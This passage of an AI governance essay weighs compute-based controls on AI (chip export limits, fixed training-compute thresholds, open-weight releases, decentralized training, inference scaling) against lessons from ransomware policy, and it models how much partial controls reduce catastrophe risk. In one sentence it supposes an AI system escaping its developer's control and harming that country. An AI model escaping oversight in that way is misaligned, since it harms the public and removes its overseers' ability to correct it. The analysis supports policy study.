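So this condition holds for a company that wants to stay among the leaders and for a state that wants to use AI throughout its economy and army, but not for a criminal who needs only a few copies of an existing model.

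### How quickly substitutes arrive

Ransomware gangs can rent new servers in days, while a country that loses access to advanced chips may need many years to make its own. Hardware is therefore a better chokepoint for AI than for ransomware. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute, through better algorithms and data.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give an early example. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because computing got cheaper and methods improved.

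Estimates of how fast language models become more compute-efficient vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7 times a year. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works, gives the highest of the three estimates.

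The table applies these rates, each assumed to stay constant, to a training run that now takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 3,200 chips are enough | Time until 32 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 times | 2.3 years | 7 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
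| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months | 20 months |

If the first row is right, a government has time to build a licensing system, but if the last row is right, that system might be obsolete before the regulator has hired its staff.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and researchers have few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of one common method could produce an estimated annual improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times. MIRI's estimate relies on subjective weights for different levels of ability. It also measures how quickly later developers catch up, which they may do partly by training on a stronger model's answers. That makes it more relevant to the spread of existing abilities than to the compute needed to reach new ones.

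There is also evidence that small developers benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. In one comparison, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress works this way, restricting chips also limits how much a developer gains from new methods. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating to runs 100,000 times larger.

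Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets those who already have a lot of compute reach a higher level than before. The largest developers therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and rules for those developers remain useful even as older abilities spread.

A lead in AI helps when the danger comes from having the best model, but not when it starts at a fixed level of capability. A state with weaker hacking tools than its rival may stay at a disadvantage even as its own tools improve. But a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon is dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere.

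Open-weight models offer a quicker way around the controls than efficiency does. If a company with thousands of chips publishes a powerful model, nobody has to wait until 32 chips can train one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Luong argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that sharing models openly has helped Chinese developers stay close to the leaders despite their shortage of compute.

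Epoch AI doubts that such developers can fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Large companies can copy good ideas too, and Epoch AI thinks distillation probably narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. The chip controls may therefore keep Chinese companies behind, though not far behind.

### Fixed thresholds

Falling compute needs are a particular problem for laws that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No policy had included a reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over another number. Hooker also gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many weights.

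That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because BLOOM was an older model and developers had learned a lot since it was built. It still shows that a law with a threshold at BLOOM's size would soon have missed better models.

Fixed thresholds can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A regulator could spend most of its time on routine commercial models and miss a smaller, more efficient one.

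Hooker recommends a threshold that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, together with a risk index based on several measures. The moving threshold would keep the number of cases manageable. But if every developer used ten times more compute, the threshold would rise tenfold, and a model dangerous enough to regulate last year might fall below it and be covered only if it scored high enough on the risk index.

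Supporters of thresholds don't generally claim that compute measures danger precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes them as one tool among many, to which regulators can add tests of what a model can do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that mistakes do little harm when the only duty is to register a model with the government. This is a good defence of using thresholds to decide whom to watch, but it's much less convincing if nobody checks the models that fall below them.

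### Spread-out training and longer answers

Developers may also be able to train a large model without gathering all the chips in one place. Newer methods reduce the need for fast connections by letting each site work alone for longer. Volunteers' computers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, and the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that an evader could lengthen the time between exchanges to disguise the traffic pattern.

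Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training projects had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up before 2030, mainly because they would struggle to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is twice the European threshold but too little for a leading model.

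Developers can also get around a training threshold by using more compute when the model answers. As a rule of thumb, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, equates each tenfold increase in compute per answer with about a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that used 10,000 times more compute per answer would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many methods stop improving well before a 10,000-fold increase, though Ord notes that companies have been raising the limit quickly.

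Using more compute to improve each answer weakens training thresholds, but it also makes users depend on the compute chokepoint again. If an answer normally costs one cent, the improved version costs $100. A criminal who wants to send a million personalised scam messages can't afford that, and stolen or published weights become less valuable. But someone who needs one very good answer to a dangerous question can easily pay $100.

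### Safe havens

Controls on cash-out and hosting often failed because the businesses involved were in Russia. But Russia doesn't protect all of its cybercriminals equally. According to Recorded Future, Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own case about a week after Western authorities acted against Cryptex and UAPS in September 2024. The committee claimed to have made nearly 100 arrests and seized roubles worth $16 million.

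Senior members of the ransomware groups Trickbot and Conti fared better. German police publicly named Vitalii Kovalev as the groups' leader, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him when it published *Dark Covenant 3.0* in October 2025. Recorded Future thinks they were treated differently because they were more useful to Russia. Leaked chats suggest that some Conti members supplied information to Russian intelligence, whereas Cryptex only moved money. Russia has also negotiated the return of convicted cybercriminals from American prisons, including Roman Seleznev, the son of a member of parliament.

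If this theory is right, foreign pressure can sometimes close a safe haven, especially for middlemen the state does not need. But the theory is hard to test. Recorded Future interprets a lack of arrests as protection and some arrests as a show for foreign governments, so almost any Russian behaviour would fit. Recorded Future also acknowledges that the evidence of contacts with the intelligence services is partly anecdotal.

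The location of the gatekeepers favours AI controls, since Washington can block a chip sale without Beijing's consent.

That advantage ends once the chips arrive. A government building its own AI has more reason to protect the work than Russia has to protect a useful hacker. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before an international agreement, or refuse inspectors access to military data centres and secret research programmes. The United States is unlikely to restrain its companies for long if it thinks China won't do the same.

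Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they can count missiles, and Barnett himself describes verifying that a developer has deleted a model's weights as an unsolved problem. The precedent therefore supports inspecting data centres before a dangerous model exists much better than removing the model afterwards.

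Governments do have one reason to control AI that Russia doesn't have to control ransomware. Ransomware operators commonly forbid attacks on Russia and its neighbours, so Moscow bears little of the harm. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could hurt the developer's own country first. This shared danger might make Washington and Beijing willing to restrain some projects, but it gives them no reason to give up a military advantage they believe they can control.

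### Partial success and delay

If a policy prevents a third of ransomware attacks, thousands of organisations may be better off. Other organisations are still attacked, but officials can examine what went wrong and try again. Critics of chokepoint controls on AI can object that a single AI catastrophe would outweigh any earlier successes.

Partial success still has some value. If nine developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping three reduces the total risk from 8.6% to 5.9%, a cut of about a third. If each has a 30% chance, stopping three reduces the total risk only from 96% to 88%. Controls that reach only some developers thus reduce the risk of a catastrophe by a much smaller proportion when each remaining developer has a high chance of causing one.

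Learning from results is also harder with AI. If a policy cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 3% to 2%, the chance of getting through ten years safely would rise from 74% to 82%. After ten safe years, officials would still have almost no idea whether the policy had worked. With ransomware, they have thousands of attacks a year to study and still struggle to identify the effect of a single measure.

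Governments can learn something from smaller failures. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, without any disaster, that a company can't suddenly sort its users by nationality. Smuggling cases show where chip controls fail. But governments can't safely test whether all their measures together would stop a catastrophic system. Barnett adds that nobody knows in advance when it will be too late to act, and so recommends acting early. However, controls that come too early burden lawful users and may speed up the search for substitutes.

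Delay can be valuable even if a dangerous ability eventually spreads. Pilz and colleagues argue that society can prepare in the period between a large developer discovering an ability and others gaining it. For example, a company whose model finds software flaws can help others fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Delay may help less in biology, because a defence can take far longer to develop than an attack.

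It is uncertain how long controls can delay AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every four months, it would then double every eight, and a sixteenfold increase would take 32 months instead of 16. The model assumes that progress in algorithms also depends on compute, and it describes a slowdown for developers in general, whereas controls on China alone would slow only some of them.

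The observed gap between American and Chinese models is shorter. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That gap isn't necessarily all due to export controls, since American companies might have led without them.

The gap can also shrink quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks may not measure the abilities Amodei meant, so the release doesn't prove him wrong. But a government that counted on having a year to prepare would have taken a large risk.

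A few months is enough time to fix many known software flaws if the developer shares what it has found and someone makes the fixes, but it is probably not enough to replace old hospital computers or build new vaccine factories.

### Criminals, states and companies

Most ransomware policy tries to make the crime less profitable, and some criminals do think in these terms. Recorded Future reports that one user on a Russian-language forum argued that legal work was more attractive because cybercriminals struggled to make much money and risked decades in prison. Others answered that cybercrime still paid better than any legal job in many poorer countries. Some ransomware groups now set a minimum ransom demand of $50,000 or require a deposit from new affiliates, much as a lawful business might respond to higher costs.

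The same reasoning should apply to criminals who use AI for fraud or extortion. If model access becomes more expensive or providers close accounts more often, some schemes will no longer be profitable. Someone who wants to kill people for a cause isn't seeking profit, so higher costs will stop that person only if they can't afford to continue.

States are also hard to deter by raising prices. China can subsidise its chipmakers for years and pay smugglers' premiums if it considers AI essential to its security. But its budget is limited, so it can buy fewer chips when each one costs more. Export controls can therefore reduce how much compute China has even if its government wants it just as much.

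A company falls somewhere in between. It needs revenue, investors, customers and a legal right to operate, so a government has many ways to influence it. Its leaders may also care about more than this year's profit. Barnett argues that people who run AI companies tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it. Fines may not deter them either, since a $1 billion fine would equal about nine days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

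For such a company, a supervised bank is a better comparison than a ransomware gang. Governments want banks to operate, but not to take risks that others would have to pay for. A bank also needs a licence, and supervisors can examine its books before anything goes wrong.

Barnett proposes measures of this kind for AI developers, including compulsory reports on what their models can do, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and interviews with staff. Government inspectors could also work permanently at the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. Such measures could reveal problems that a cloud provider's billing records would not, such as a skipped safety test.

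Supervision has its own weaknesses. Without credible penalties, companies may ignore it, as American banks did before 1985. AI regulators also have few records comparable to the long history of loans and losses that bank supervisors use to judge risk. Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of danger.

A bank's failure is also easier to survive than the worst AI accident Barnett has in mind. Governments can guarantee deposits or sell the bank to a competitor over a weekend, but they can't recall a dangerous model after its weights have spread. The nuclear plant may be the closer comparison for that danger, because its operator must satisfy the regulator before switching on the reactor.
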